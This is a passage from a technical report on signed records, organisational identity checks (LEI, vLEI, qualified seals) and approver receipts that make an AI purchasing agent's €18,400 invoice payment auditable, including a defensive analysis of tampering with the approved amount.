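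Schrock's remedy is a small block that any of these formats could carry. It either contains the approval itself, with the approver's name and signature, or refers to it by digest. The reference form lets a company keep the name out of the main record until someone needs it. Several rules then apply whatever the surrounding format:

- A field that merely asserts that a human approved does not count as evidence. The verifier needs the approval itself, and its digest or signatures must check out.
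- The approval must be for the same action as the record. If it belongs to another payment, it is invalid and not just weaker.
- A missing approval never counts as consent. If the relying party's policy requires one, the evidence is insufficient.
- If a record contains both forms, they must match.

These rules make sense even for someone who never uses Schrock's format. They also show why adding another name field to an existing record would not be enough.

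### A minimum set and an extended set

A field belongs in the minimum set if a relying party needs it to tell who answers for the action and in what role, or to check that information. The extended set helps with the usual next steps, such as finding the right person to contact or working out whether the software failed.

Several of the fields exist because a bare name is ambiguous. An identifier means little without its issuing scheme, the register or directory that assigned it. "Employee 0192" could be both Ruiz at Harbour Foods and a driver at Corvo Freight. Toraman notes that any two issuers may use the same string for different things, so a relying party has to supply the context. Mih and colleagues go further and require records from different parties to specify the code list and version of any coded value they share.

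An `asserted_by` field is also useful because it identifies who made each claim. The recorder signs the whole record, which makes every line look equally reliable. But the platform provider knows first-hand when its software released the payment, while it usually has only Harbour Foods' word for who the controller is. The field cannot make a claim true, and the recorder could fill it in wrongly, but an auditor can use it to work out where to look for the original evidence.

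The basis of authority records why a party has its role. It might be a purchase order for the principal, the signed configuration for the deploying organisation, and the company's payment rule for the approver. The field should refer to a particular version of the document. If Harbour Foods raises its approval threshold to €20,000 in November, a link to "the payment rule" will lead to the new version and make October's approval look unnecessary.

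| Field | Content | Who asserts it | How to check it | Effective time | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action digest | Fingerprint of the exact payment instruction | Recorder | Compute it again from the instruction | Fixed before approval | Minimum |
| Role | Principal, deploying organisation, approver and so on | Deploying organisation, except for the provider's own role | Compare with contracts and configuration | When the action ran; for an approver, when they decided | Minimum, for the first three roles |
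| Status | "Identified", "none" or "unknown" | Whoever asserts the entry | Compare with the rule given as its basis | Same as the entry | Minimum |
| Identifier and issuing scheme | A code and the register that issued it | The organisation, for itself and its staff | Look it up in that register | Valid at the entry's effective time | Minimum, if the status is "identified" |
| Basis of authority | A contract, configuration or rule, with its version | Whoever asserts the role | Obtain that version and read it | In force at the entry's effective time | Minimum, including for "none" |
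| Approver's decision and evidence | "Approved" or "refused", and the digest of the signed decision | Approver | Check the signature and compare the action digests | The moment of decision | Minimum, if a person decided |
| Source and effective time of each entry | Who makes the claim, and when it was true | Recorder | Compare with that party's own records | The stated time | Minimum |
| Recorder and signature | The system that wrote the record, and its signature | Recorder | Check the signature and whose key it is | When the recorder signed | Minimum |
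| Readable name | "Harbour Foods", "Ana Ruiz" | Same as the identifier | Compare with the register | Same as the identifier | Extended |
| Agent owner | A reference to the post | Deploying organisation | Ask who held the post that day | When the action ran | Extended |
| Platform provider and model version | Who ran the software, and which model it used | Platform provider | Check the contract and release records, or runtime attestation | When the action ran | Extended |
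| Contact route | An address for questions and disputes | Deploying organisation | Write to it | When the reader needs it | Extended |
| Links to other records | Trace identifier and delegation chain | Recorder and other participants | Find the matching records | While the whole task ran | Extended |

Every field except the contact route describes the day of the payment and should stay as it was. A contact address is useful only if it works when somebody writes to it, perhaps years later, so it should be a shared address or a web page rather than Okafor's personal mailbox. If the address stops working, the rest of the record is no less reliable.

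The minimum set is enough for a low-risk action that is easy to undo, such as requesting a price list. Harbour Foods should use the extended set for payments, because a payment error may come from the platform or the model, and recording a few more lines takes very little work compared with an investigation.

### The record of the €18,400 payment

The record below contains both sets. It uses none of the proposed formats because none has a place for everything. The digests and signature are shortened, and the identifiers are invented.

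```json
{
  "format": "example-action-record/1",
  "record_id": "hf-000731",
  "trace_id": "order-8841",
  "action": {
    "content": {
      "type": "pay_invoice",
      "invoice": "INV-20417",
      "payee_account": "supplier-account-55",
      "amount": "18400.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount_basis": "total including VAT"
    },
    "digest": "sha256:7be1...",
    "executed_at": "2026-10-14T10:00:00Z",
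    "result": "confirmed",
    "result_digest": "sha256:c04a..."
  },
  "agent": {
    "id": "buy-7",
    "scheme": "harbour-foods-agents",
    "model_version": "example-model-4.2"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00", "buy-7"],
  "parties": [
    {
      "role": "principal",
      "status": "identified",
      "name": "Harbour Foods",
      "id": "HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00",
      "scheme": "lei",
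      "basis": "purchase-order PO-8841",
      "asserted_by": "deploying_organisation",
      "effective_at": "2026-10-14T10:00:00Z"
    },
    {
      "role": "deploying_organisation",
      "status": "identified",
      "name": "Harbour Foods",
      "id": "HARBOURFOODSEXAMPL00",
      "scheme": "lei",
      "basis": "agent-configuration buy-7, version 12",
      "contact": "agent-questions@harbourfoods.example",
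      "asserted_by": "deploying_organisation",
      "effective_at": "2026-10-14T10:00:00Z"
    },
    {
      "role": "approver",
      "status": "identified",
      "name": "Ana Ruiz",
      "id": "0192",
      "scheme": "harbour-foods-staff",
      "capacity": "controller",
      "basis": "payment-rule PR-3, version 5",
      "decision": "approved",
      "evidence": {
        "format": "signed-approval",
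        "digest": "sha256:51d9..."
      },
      "asserted_by": "approver",
      "effective_at": "2026-10-14T09:52:00Z"
    },
    {
      "role": "agent_owner",
      "status": "identified",
      "id": "buy-7-owner",
      "scheme": "harbour-foods-posts",
      "basis": "agent-register entry buy-7",
      "asserted_by": "deploying_organisation",
      "effective_at": "2026-10-14T10:00:00Z"
    },
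    {
      "role": "platform_provider",
      "status": "identified",
      "id": "platform.example",
      "scheme": "dns",
      "basis": "service-contract SC-118",
      "asserted_by": "platform_provider",
      "effective_at": "2026-10-14T10:00:00Z"
    }
  ],
  "recorder": {
    "id": "recorder.platform.example",
    "scheme": "dns"
  },
  "recorded_at": "2026-10-14T10:00:02Z",
  "time_source": "platform provider's server clock",
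  "signature": {
    "algorithm": "ed25519",
    "key_id": "recorder-key-7",
    "value": "9f3c..."
  }
}
```

In the record's opening lines, `format` identifies the rules software should use to read the record. `record_id` distinguishes this record from all others by the same recorder. The record shares its `trace_id` with other records from the same order, including the record of the delivery that Corvo Freight's agent books afterwards.

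`content` holds the payment instruction, and everything in it existed before the payment ran. `type` gives the kind of action, `invoice` identifies the bill, and `payee_account` shows where the money goes. `amount` is stored as text because programs can write the same number in different ways, which would change the digest. `currency` is included because 18,400 could be euros or dollars, and `amount_basis` shows that the figure includes tax. Mih and colleagues require an amount to have a stated currency, tax treatment and rounding before anyone compares it across companies. This record leaves rounding to the format's definition.

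`digest` is the action digest of the `content` block alone. It leaves out the time and result because Ruiz could not have known them when she approved the payment. Everyone who computes it must first arrange the data in the same way. Several of the drafts do this with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard that fixes details such as field order.

`executed_at` is the moment the platform released the payment to the bank. The format must define this explicitly, because "the time of the payment" could also mean the moment the bank accepted it. `result` is "confirmed" because the bank replied, and `result_digest` is the fingerprint of that reply. This follows Mih's rule that a record may list an effect as confirmed only if it contains a digest of the response received. If the bank had not replied, the right value for `result` would be "dispatched".

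The agent's `id` and `scheme` identify buy-7 in Harbour Foods' own list of agents. The platform provider supplies `model_version`. `delegation_chain` is short here because Harbour Foods gave the task directly to buy-7.

The `role` and `status` fields show that the record identifies a principal. `name` is for human readers, while `id` and `scheme` can be used to check the principal's identity. The scheme here is the LEI, a 20-character code for legal entities, and the code shown is a dummy. `basis` is the purchase order that created the debt, which the supplier can compare with its own copy. `asserted_by` shows that Harbour Foods makes the claim as the deploying organisation, and `effective_at` shows that the claim was true when the payment ran.

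**The deploying organisation.** The name and code deliberately repeat those of the principal, so that only this entry would change if an accounting firm took over buy-7. Its `basis` is version 12 of the agent's configuration, which contains the limits Harbour Foods had set. `contact` is a shared mailbox. The last two lines mean the same as before.

**The approver.** Ruiz's `id` is her staff number, and `scheme` identifies whose staff list it comes from. `capacity` is the post in which she acted. It is separate from her name because the company's rule requires approval from the controller, not from Ruiz by name. `basis` points to the version of that rule in force in October. `decision` serves the same purpose as the FDA's "meaning of the signature".

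`evidence` gives the type and digest of the document that proves the approval, following Schrock's reference form. The document contains her signature, the action digest and details of what she saw on her screen. Here `asserted_by` is the approver, so the claim can be accepted only if that document passes verification. `effective_at` is 09:52, eight minutes before the payment. An approval dated 10:05, after the payment, would be a ratification. The time alone does not prove the order, because whoever controls a clock can set it back.

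The entry for the **agent owner** doesn't name a person. Its `id` refers to a post, owner of buy-7, in Harbour Foods' register of posts, and its `basis` refers to the register entry that created that post. The register lists Ben Okafor as the holder on 14 October. When someone else takes over, Harbour Foods doesn't have to reissue old records, but it has to keep the register's history.

The **platform provider** is identified by its internet domain. It makes this claim about itself, and its service contract with Harbour Foods is the `basis`. Harbour Foods holds the other copy of the contract, so neither company has to rely entirely on the other's word.

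In the closing lines, `recorder` identifies the recorder, which here belongs to the platform provider. `recorded_at` is two seconds after the payment, and `time_source` shows that the times come from the provider's own clock. In `signature`, `algorithm` names the signing method, `key_id` identifies the key, and `value` contains the signature, which covers the rest of the record. Verifying that the signed claims are true requires the checks in the field table.

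### When nobody approved the action

For the €4,000 invoice, the approver entry would look like this:

```json
{
  "role": "approver",
  "status": "none",
  "basis": "payment-rule PR-3, version 5",
  "asserted_by": "deploying_organisation",
  "effective_at": "2026-10-14T11:30:00Z"
}
```

An auditor can check an approval entry of "none" against the rule. Version 5 requires approval only above €10,000, so "none" is consistent with a payment of €4,000 but would reveal a breach on the €18,400 payment. If the field were missing, the auditor could not tell whether the rule didn't require approval, Ruiz never gave it, the recorder lost it, or the format had no place for it.

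"None" should mean only that the role had no holder under the stated rule. If the approval service was offline and the recorder could not find out what had happened, the correct status is "unknown", and a relying party that needs an approval should treat the approval as missing. If Ruiz said no, the status is "identified" and the decision is "refused". Schrock counts a signed refusal as evidence in its own right, and Mih requires a record of blocked and refused actions as well as completed ones. If a log contained only successful payments, a reader could not tell from it whether the approval step had ever stopped one.

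The "none" entry does not prove that no human approved the payment, since someone might have discussed it by phone. Schrock allows a stronger statement about a missing approval only if a verifier signs a description of where and when it searched and reports that it found nothing. That would be excessive for a routine €4,000 invoice but could be worthwhile in a dispute over the larger payment.

The way to add the `parties` list differs between the proposed formats. Toraman's format rejects any record with an unknown field, so the list would have to be a separate signed document that gives the record's digest. Sahu's format accepts unknown fields but leaves them outside the signature, so someone could replace Harbour Foods with another company in the newest record without invalidating its signature. Only the next record in the chain would expose the change, because it contains a digest of the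 whole previous line. Putting the list inside the signed `params` field avoids this. The capsule can cite an outside document by its digest, and the capsule's identifier covers that citation.

Harbour Foods should therefore keep `parties` as a self-contained block and copy the action digest into it whenever the block leaves the main record. If one of these drafts becomes a standard with different field names, the company can then change the surrounding format without working out again who is accountable for what.

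## Verifying the organisation

The record of the €18,400 payment identifies Harbour Foods by name and a 20-character code. Both are public, so anyone could copy them into a record about another agent. A relying party therefore has to check whether Harbour Foods is a real legal entity and, separately, whether that entity is accountable for buy-7.

Either check can succeed while the other fails. A fraudster who copies the real company's code passes the first check and should fail the second. Someone who trades as "Harbour Foods" without registering a company may be able to prove that they run the agent, but the supplier would have no company to invoice or sue.

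For the second check, Harbour Foods needs to sign a statement that buy-7 acts for it and that a particular recorder key signs buy-7's records. The deploying organisation's entry in the action record can then include the digest of this agent statement in an `evidence` field, like the one for Ruiz's approval. The available methods differ mainly in how firmly they establish that the key that signs the statement belongs to Harbour Foods.

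### Names and web domains

If buy-7 only says in a message that it works for Harbour Foods, nobody has checked the claim. The relying party can look the name up in a company register, but the register can't show who sent the message.

Control of a web domain is easy to test. The relying party asks Harbour Foods to publish a random number at harbourfoods.example, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Harbour Foods can also keep its agent statement at a fixed address there. A supplier who has exchanged invoices through that domain for five years might reasonably need no further proof.

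A stranger learns much less, because anybody could register harbour-foods.example, with a hyphen, and pass the same test. *AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on identifying the owners of agents, would let relying parties require both proof of domain control and a check on the legal entity.

Looking up who registered a domain doesn't reliably identify the organisation behind it. For a 2010 report to ICANN, which coordinates domain names, researchers from NORC at the University of Chicago tried to trace the registrants of 1,419 domains. They could fully confirm the details of only 23%, although about twice as many passed a looser test. Some of the failures meant only that the researchers couldn't reach anyone, not that the registered name was false.

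ICANN's later checks tested whether contact details worked but not who they belonged to. ICANN suspended the checks in 2018, when EU data protection law led registrars to hide most registrants' details. The EU's NIS2 directive now requires registrars to verify registration data and publish companies' data, so European records should improve.

### Legal names in certificates

A website's certificate links its domain to a cryptographic key. Most certificates show only that the applicant controlled the domain. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the issuing authority must also find the company in an official register, confirm that it has a real place of business, and verify that the applicant was entitled to act for it.

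Browsers used to display the validated company name beside the web address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll spent $100 to incorporate a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and $77 on an EV certificate for it. Some browsers then showed the same name for Carroll's site as for the payment company Stripe, which is incorporated in Delaware. The check had worked as designed, since both companies existed. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar. Research at Google had found that people hardly reacted when the name disappeared.

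Software can do better than people here. An EV certificate also contains the company's registration number and place of incorporation, and a program that compared these details would have distinguished the Kentucky company from the Delaware one. Relying parties should therefore match identifiers and use names only for display.

A web certificate still covers only a website. It helps with the second check if Harbour Foods publishes its agent statement on that site, but anyone who broke into the site could replace an unsigned statement with their own.

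### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) avoids the problem of shared names by giving each legal entity its own code. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit organisation, oversees the system. Accredited issuers check what a company tells them against official sources before they assign a code. *The LEI in Numbers*, by GLEIF's chief executive Alexandre Kech (2026), reports that by the end of June 2026 issuers had confirmed all the data for 87.9% of LEIs against public authoritative sources.

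Issuers recheck the data each year, but only if the company renews. For August 2026, GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) lists 1,195,418 lapsed LEIs against 3,157,150 active entities, or about 38%. LEI Worldwide, which sells renewals, uses GLEIF's April figures in *LEI renewal* (2026) to put the rate at 60% in the United States, 55% in the United Kingdom, 22% in Germany and 15% in India. India's central bank ties the LEI to banking obligations, so companies there notice quickly when it lapses. The vendor most often sees LEIs lapse because the employee who registered them has changed jobs.

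A lapsed LEI normally belongs to a company that still operates, because issuers mark the codes of closed companies "retired". But the company may have moved, merged or changed its name since the last check. Hood's draft would treat a lapsed LEI as invalid, which seems too strict for ordinary trade because it would reject most American holders. A supplier who finds that Harbour Foods' LEI has lapsed should check the national company register instead, which usually takes a few minutes.

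GLEIF also reports an average data quality score of 99.99 out of 100. The score measures how well records satisfy GLEIF's own rules, and a record correctly marked "lapsed" evidently satisfies them. Of the 3,990 user challenges closed in August, 2,750 (69%) led to an update, although the report's summary gives the figure as around 80%. Users challenge entries they already suspect are wrong, so neither figure is an error rate for the whole register. But the automated checks find so few failures that most of the corrected entries had probably passed them.

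Less often, an entity has more than one Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Issuers have marked 6,483 LEIs as duplicates for this reason. Software that compares the codes could treat such an entity as two separate ones.

Even a current LEI settles only the first question. In Hood's draft, an LEI in an agent's identity document proves that the document's issuer recorded a company as the agent's owner and that the company is in the register. If the issuer is the platform provider, the supplier still has only the provider's claim as evidence that Harbour Foods agreed.

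### A vLEI chain for Harbour Foods

With the signed form of the code, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), Harbour Foods can prove that it is the company the code belongs to. The vLEI is a digital credential tied to cryptographic keys. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) contains the rules for issuing one to a company. For Harbour Foods, the process would run as follows:

1. GLEIF accredits a vLEI issuer and gives it a credential of its own, under GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026).
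2. The issuer confirms that someone at Harbour Foods has authority to sign for the company. This person appoints authorised representatives, at least three if the company has enough suitable people.
3. The issuer checks the representatives' identities and meets them live, usually by video. It bans video filters and avatars, presumably because of deepfakes. Each representative signs a one-time challenge to show that they control their key.
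4. One employee of the issuer creates and signs the credential, and a second approves it. At least two representatives of Harbour Foods must sign to accept it, unless the company has only one.
5. The representatives can then authorise the issuer to give an officer, such as the chief financial officer, a separate credential for that role.

A supplier checks the chain in the opposite direction. It starts with the officer's signature on the agent statement and follows the credentials through Harbour Foods and the issuer to GLEIF. It also confirms that none of the credentials has been revoked.

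A valid vLEI is much stronger evidence than a copied code, but it proves less than some of the publicity suggests. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) points out that a hardware key cannot prove that an agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam, and presents the vLEI as the solution. A vLEI would identify the importer, but proving that it is licensed would require separate evidence. GLEIF's rules state that a valid vLEI "does not assert that the Legal Entity is trustworthy, honest" or compliant with any laws.

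The same rules make Harbour Foods liable if its representatives misuse the credential. This could help a supplier, although contract law determines whether someone outside the agreement can enforce the clause.

### What GLEIF has proposed for agents

The existing chain ends with a person. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026), a working paper that doesn't represent GLEIF's official position, proposes extending the chain with an Agent Mandate Credential, which an officer would issue to the agent. The credential would list the actions the agent may take, any transaction limits, the permitted counterparties, and the mandate's start and end dates. The officer's key history would record the creation of the agent's identifier, linking the agent to that officer from the start.

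The paper's first pilot idea closely resembles buy-7's work. An agent receives a supplier's invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery confirmation, prepares the payment and presents its credentials. The payment provider follows the chain to the company and confirms that the mandate is still valid and covers the payment. A separate policy engine checks information that can change hourly, such as sanctions lists and the remaining spending limit. These checks can't rely on the credential alone because its content was fixed when the officer issued it.

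The working paper has no formal data format for the mandate yet, and payment providers have no standard interface for checking it. GLEIF also hasn't settled whether an agent could pass its mandate to another agent. The credential can't show that the software running at the moment of payment is the configuration the officer authorised. Runtime attestation might show this, but the paper leaves linking it to the credential for future work.

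Hood tries to reach the same result with existing credentials. In the draft, an officer uses a vLEI "authorization" credential to approve a specific agent. But according to GLEIF's *Digital Identification and Verification using LEIs*, the authorisation credential in the current system is for instructing an issuer to create or revoke role credentials. Hood's use appears to go well beyond that purpose, and the draft invites GLEIF to comment.

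Verification is unlikely to be too slow for invoices. GLEIF estimates that checking a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the verifier already has the relevant keys and revocation data, and several seconds if it must fetch everything. A delay of several seconds is trivial for an €18,400 payment but could be too slow for agents that buy data in tiny amounts thousands of times a day. Storing the fetched data saves time, but the verifier then relies on older revocation data.

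There is little practical experience with verifying the organisation behind an AI agent. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes Agent-Anchor, a hackathon prototype that lets a customer check during a call which company a voice agent belongs to.

### Qualified seals and business wallets

A qualified electronic seal is roughly the digital equivalent of a company stamp under EU law. A provider supervised by a national authority verifies the company and the person acting for it, then issues a certificate in the company's name. The company must keep the sealing key in approved hardware, which the provider often runs. Under Article 35 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that sealed data is intact and comes from the company named in the certificate.

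This presumption is the main advantage of a qualified seal over a vLEI. If the supplier presented the court with an agent statement bearing Harbour Foods' qualified seal, Harbour Foods would have to give the court reason to doubt it. The US rules on electronic transactions discussed earlier give signatures no comparable status.

The presumption also makes careless automation of the seal dangerous. If buy-7 could seal any order, an attacker who took over the agent could produce orders that a court would presume came from Harbour Foods. It is safer for authorised staff to seal the agent statement, with its limits and expiry date, and for the agent to sign orders with an ordinary key. A seal doesn't show which employee used it or whether that employee followed the company's rules.

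European Business Wallets would combine such tools in one official system for identification, signing and document exchange. The European Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reported in June that, under the Council's position, actions through a wallet would generally have the same legal effect as paper procedures, subject to national requirements. EU leaders wanted a final agreement by the end of 2026. GLEIF argues in its working paper that wallets would need extra functions for agents, particularly for delegating authority and proving mandates. Harbour Foods can't plan its payment records around the wallets yet.

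### Should agents have to register?

Estonia is considering a more direct approach. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Liina Vahtras wrote in September 2026 that the Estonian government had begun developing a state-backed registration system in June. Vahtras is managing director of e-Residency, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Under the current proposal, a person would receive a registered number and could link one or more agents to it. The law would treat an agent's actions as those of a machine for which that person is liable. Private companies could also see whether a person or a machine had carried out an operation.

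The strongest reason for registration is that the law can't assign responsibility in practice if nobody can find the responsible party. Werbach argues for a registration framework on this basis in *Agents, Inc*, and adds that some claims also need a source of money to pay them. A registered number would be especially useful for a consumer's agent, because consumers don't appear in company registers.

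It fits Harbour Foods less well. Vahtras doesn't explain which natural person would answer for a company's agent. If it were Okafor, he would be personally liable for the company's payments, which is close to the scapegoat problem described earlier. An Estonian-style scheme for businesses should let the company itself hold the number.

There are also good reasons not to make registration compulsory. Companies may run many agents for a few minutes each, and a separate official entry for every one would be slow to create and quickly out of date. GLEIF's working paper raises the same concern about credentials that depend on an outside issuer at every step. Estonia's design partly avoids the problem by letting several agents share a number.

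A register can also list many agents without identifying who is responsible for them. Concordium reports in *The ERC-8004 Accountability Gap* that more than 200,000 agents are registered under ERC-8004, an emerging identity standard on the Ethereum blockchain, but that it is structurally unclear who is responsible for what they do. Concordium runs a competing blockchain, so it has an interest in making this criticism.

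Enforcement would be difficult too. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing mostly about consumers' agents, that some agents work inside a customer's own browser or app and look exactly like the customer. A service can't reject an unregistered agent it can't detect. The burden would fall mostly on honest companies, since fraudsters could pose as people.

Requiring a company that is already in a public register to register each agent would therefore add little to what a signed agent statement provides. There is a better case for a voluntary register for individuals, particularly if services accept higher-value transactions from agents that use it.

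### Matching the check to the stakes

A relying party should ask how much it would lose if the name were wrong and whether it could recover the money or goods. It can then choose the cheapest evidence whose failure would cause only a loss it could bear. The evidence should cover both the legal entity and its link to the agent. The prices below are approximate and vary by provider. For the vLEI, GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* states only that each issuer sets its own fees.

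| Evidence | Cost and delay for Harbour Foods | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared name | None | Sending a public price list |
| Control of a domain | About €10 to €20 a year; minutes | Small, reversible orders, or a domain the partner already knows |
| Certificate with a validated legal name | From tens to several hundred euros a year; often several days | A new partner and a moderate loss |
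| LEI, with an agent statement published on the company's domain | Usually under €100 a year; hours to days | Regular trade between companies |
| vLEI | The issuer's fee, plus a live meeting with representatives | A large or irreversible transaction between strangers |
| Qualified seal | Often a few hundred euros a year; days or longer | A large transaction that might end in an EU court |
| European Business Wallet | Not yet available | Future use |

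The right check for the €18,400 invoice depends on who is checking. The supplier risks little by receiving the money. It took a larger risk earlier, when it accepted an order from buy-7 and perhaps shipped the goods before payment. If it had traded with Harbour Foods for years, it should have looked up the LEI or company registration and confirmed the agent statement once, by calling a phone number it already had, because a number supplied by the agent would prove nothing. After that, the supplier only needs to check each order's signature and that Harbour Foods hasn't withdrawn the statement.

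If the two companies had never dealt with each other, the supplier would be justified in asking for a vLEI or a statement with a qualified seal before shipping €18,400 of goods on credit. If Harbour Foods had neither, the supplier could ask for payment in advance, which costs less than an investigation. Loosemore similarly recommends limits and fresh confirmation for consequential actions when an agent brings no evidence. Corvo Freight, which risks perhaps a few hundred euros on a delivery booking, could reasonably accept a statement on a domain it knows.

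The auditor arrives months later and can't repeat the supplier's check as it stood on 14 October, so the supplier should keep the agent statement, a dated copy of the register entry, and a note of which method it used. Hood's draft requires relying parties to state the method. It also sensibly treats the result as "indeterminate" when the register is offline. A company may then accept the risk and proceed, but it must record that it did so and must not count the check as passed.

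## Verifying the person who approved the action

After confirming that Harbour Foods exists and that buy-7 works for it, the auditor still needs to check the record's approver entry. The statement that Ana Ruiz approved the €18,400 payment depends on five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Usual evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour Foods knows who Ana Ruiz is | Identity documents and staff records | It hired someone who used a false name |
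| A particular key belongs to her | An entry in a directory of approvers' keys | An administrator entered another key under her name |
| That key signed this exact payment | A signature that covers the action digest | The signature belongs to another invoice |
| She signed before the payment ran | Evidence from a system that saw both events | She signed afterwards to fill a gap |
| She had authority to approve it | The payment rule and her post | The rule required a different officer |

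*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed document, the authorisation receipt, as evidence that an approver's key signed one exact action before it ran. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, develops the format. Version 12 of the draft, from August 2026, is an individual submission to the IETF.

### Identifying Ana Ruiz

Identity proofing means establishing that a person is who they claim to be. Harbour Foods did most of this by checking Ruiz's passport and references when it hired her. The check is weaker for someone the company has met only by video. US prosecutors have brought cases over North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. NIST, the US standards agency, grades identity proofing in three levels, and only the highest requires a trained person to check the applicant on site.

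Schrock leaves identity proofing out of scope. A receipt can show that the key enrolled for staff number 0192 signed the payment, but Harbour Foods has to vouch that 0192 is Ana Ruiz. For an invoice this is usually enough, because the auditor can ask the personnel department and talk to Ruiz.

An outsider who doesn't want to rely on Harbour Foods could ask for a qualified electronic signature, the personal counterpart of the qualified seal. A supervised provider checks the signer's identity, and EU law gives the signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The EU's digital identity wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, will let people make such signatures. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that WE BUILD, a consortium testing the wallets for business, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry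 body behind passkeys, see the wallets as part of a foundation of trust for AI agents.

Verifying Ruiz's legal identity would not by itself show that she is Harbour Foods' controller. The company could confirm her position with a vLEI role credential or its own signed directory.

### Linking her to a key

Schrock's draft gives each organisation a signed Approver Directory. An entry contains the approver's identifier, public key, roles, and the dates between which the key is valid. It also states who holds the private key, which Schrock sorts into three classes:

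- **Class A:** The key stays on Ruiz's phone or a security key. She must unlock it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN for every approval.
- **Class B:** The key is in software that she controls.
- **Class C:** The approval service holds the key and signs for her after she logs in. Schrock keeps this class only to describe older systems, and advises relying parties to treat the result as the service's own claim.

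Class A is the right choice for payments, but if Ruiz gives her assistant the PIN, the assistant's approvals will look exactly like hers.

The directory is also a target. If the platform provider runs the approval service and controls the directory, it can't sign with the key on Ruiz's phone, but it can enter a second key under her name and sign with that. The draft therefore requires the directory to be signed with a key that Harbour Foods controls. If the approval service maintains the directory, an administrator at Harbour Foods or a group of existing approvers must also sign each new entry. A verifier must treat a directory signed only by the service as the service's own claim, even if every approver uses a class A key. Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet apply this last rule.

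### Signing the exact payment

When buy-7 proposes the payment, the approval service describes it in an Action Object and computes the object's SHA-256 digest. It then prepares an Authorization Context, which is the document Ruiz signs. For the invoice, the two could look like this, with invented identifiers and shortened digests:

```json
{
  "action": {
    "ep_version": "1.0",
    "action_type": "invoice.pay",
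    "target": {
      "system": "payments.platform.example",
      "resource": "invoice/INV-20417"
    },
    "parameters": {
      "type": "pay_invoice",
      "invoice": "INV-20417",
      "payee_account": "supplier-account-55",
      "amount": "18400.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount_basis": "total including VAT"
    },
    "initiator": "harbour-foods-agents:buy-7",
    "policy_id": "payment-rule:PR-3@v5",
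    "requested_at": "2026-10-14T09:47:58Z"
  },
  "context": {
    "ep_version": "1.0",
    "context_type": "ep.signoff.v1",
    "action_hash": "sha256:e83d...",
    "policy_id": "payment-rule:PR-3@v5",
    "policy_hash": "sha256:20bf...",
    "initiator": "harbour-foods-agents:buy-7",
    "authorization_instance": "b64u:T5xk...",
    "audience": "https://payments.platform.example",
    "approver": "harbour-foods-staff:0192",
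    "approver_index": 1,
    "required_approvals": 1,
    "nonce": "b64u:K2vd...",
    "issued_at": "2026-10-14T09:48:00Z",
    "expires_at": "2026-10-14T10:03:00Z",
    "display_hash": "sha256:b6a4...",
    "prev_receipt_hash": "sha256:0c97..."
  }
}
```

`action_hash` ties the context to the payment, and `policy_hash` ties it to the exact text of the payment rule. If Harbour Foods replaces version 5 of the rule before the payment runs, Ruiz's approval no longer counts.

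`audience` is the system that should act on the approval, here the platform's payment gateway. Any other payment system must reject the approval. `nonce` is a random number used for one signature only, so that nobody can pass off an old approval as a new one. `authorization_instance` is a second random value that identifies the whole approval attempt. The payment gateway, or another component that the relying party trusts, has to issue it, because an approval service that generated the value could assemble an attempt from old signatures.

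The validity window is 15 minutes, as in the draft's example. Ruiz signed at 09:52 and the payment ran at 10:00, so both events fall inside it. If she had been in a meeting until 10:05, the service would have had to ask again. Harbour Foods can choose another length in its policy. A short window leaves less time for the facts to change after approval, but it may hurry the approver.

The last two fields hold a digest of what the approval screen displayed and a link to the previous receipt in the service's log.

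Ruiz's device must build the text on her screen from the Action Object itself, not from a separate description that could differ from it. When she unlocks her key, the device signs the digest of the context. The gateway receives the object, context, signature and proof of her directory entry as one bundle, checks them, and returns "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". It returns "indeterminate" when, for example, a revocation service is offline, and it must not treat that result as a pass.

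The gateway marks the approval as used before paying and will reject a second attempt to use it. However, a separate payment system that doesn't share the gateway's records could still accept the same approval. An auditor can't rule that out from the receipt alone.

The Action Object's digest (`e83d...`) differs from the one in Harbour Foods' action record (`7be1...`) because the object also includes the initiator, the rule and the request time. Schrock forbids verifiers to assume that digests from different formats match. The relying party must first choose an exact mapping between them. Here the mapping can be simple: `parameters` is a copy of the record's `content` block, so the digest of `parameters` alone must equal `7be1...`.

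### Changing the amount by one euro

Suppose an attacker inside the platform wants to use Ruiz's approval of an €18,400 payment to pay €18,401. Which check fails depends on what the attacker alters.

| What the attacker alters | What fails |
|---|---|
| Only the amount in the Action Object | The gateway recomputes the action digest and gets a different value |
| The amount and the digest stated beside it | The context Ruiz signed still contains the old digest |
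| The amount, the digest and the context | Her signature doesn't match the new context |
| Only the payment instruction sent to the bank | Nothing in the approval fails; the gateway must compare the instruction with the approved action |

An attacker would need a new signature from Ruiz's device to get past the first three rows. The last row is more worrying because a gateway could verify her approval correctly and then pay a different amount. Schrock requires implementers to test for cases where an approval of one action is presented for another. The auditor should also compare the approved amount with the bank statement, since a compromised platform could write the approved amount in its own record even if it paid a different one.

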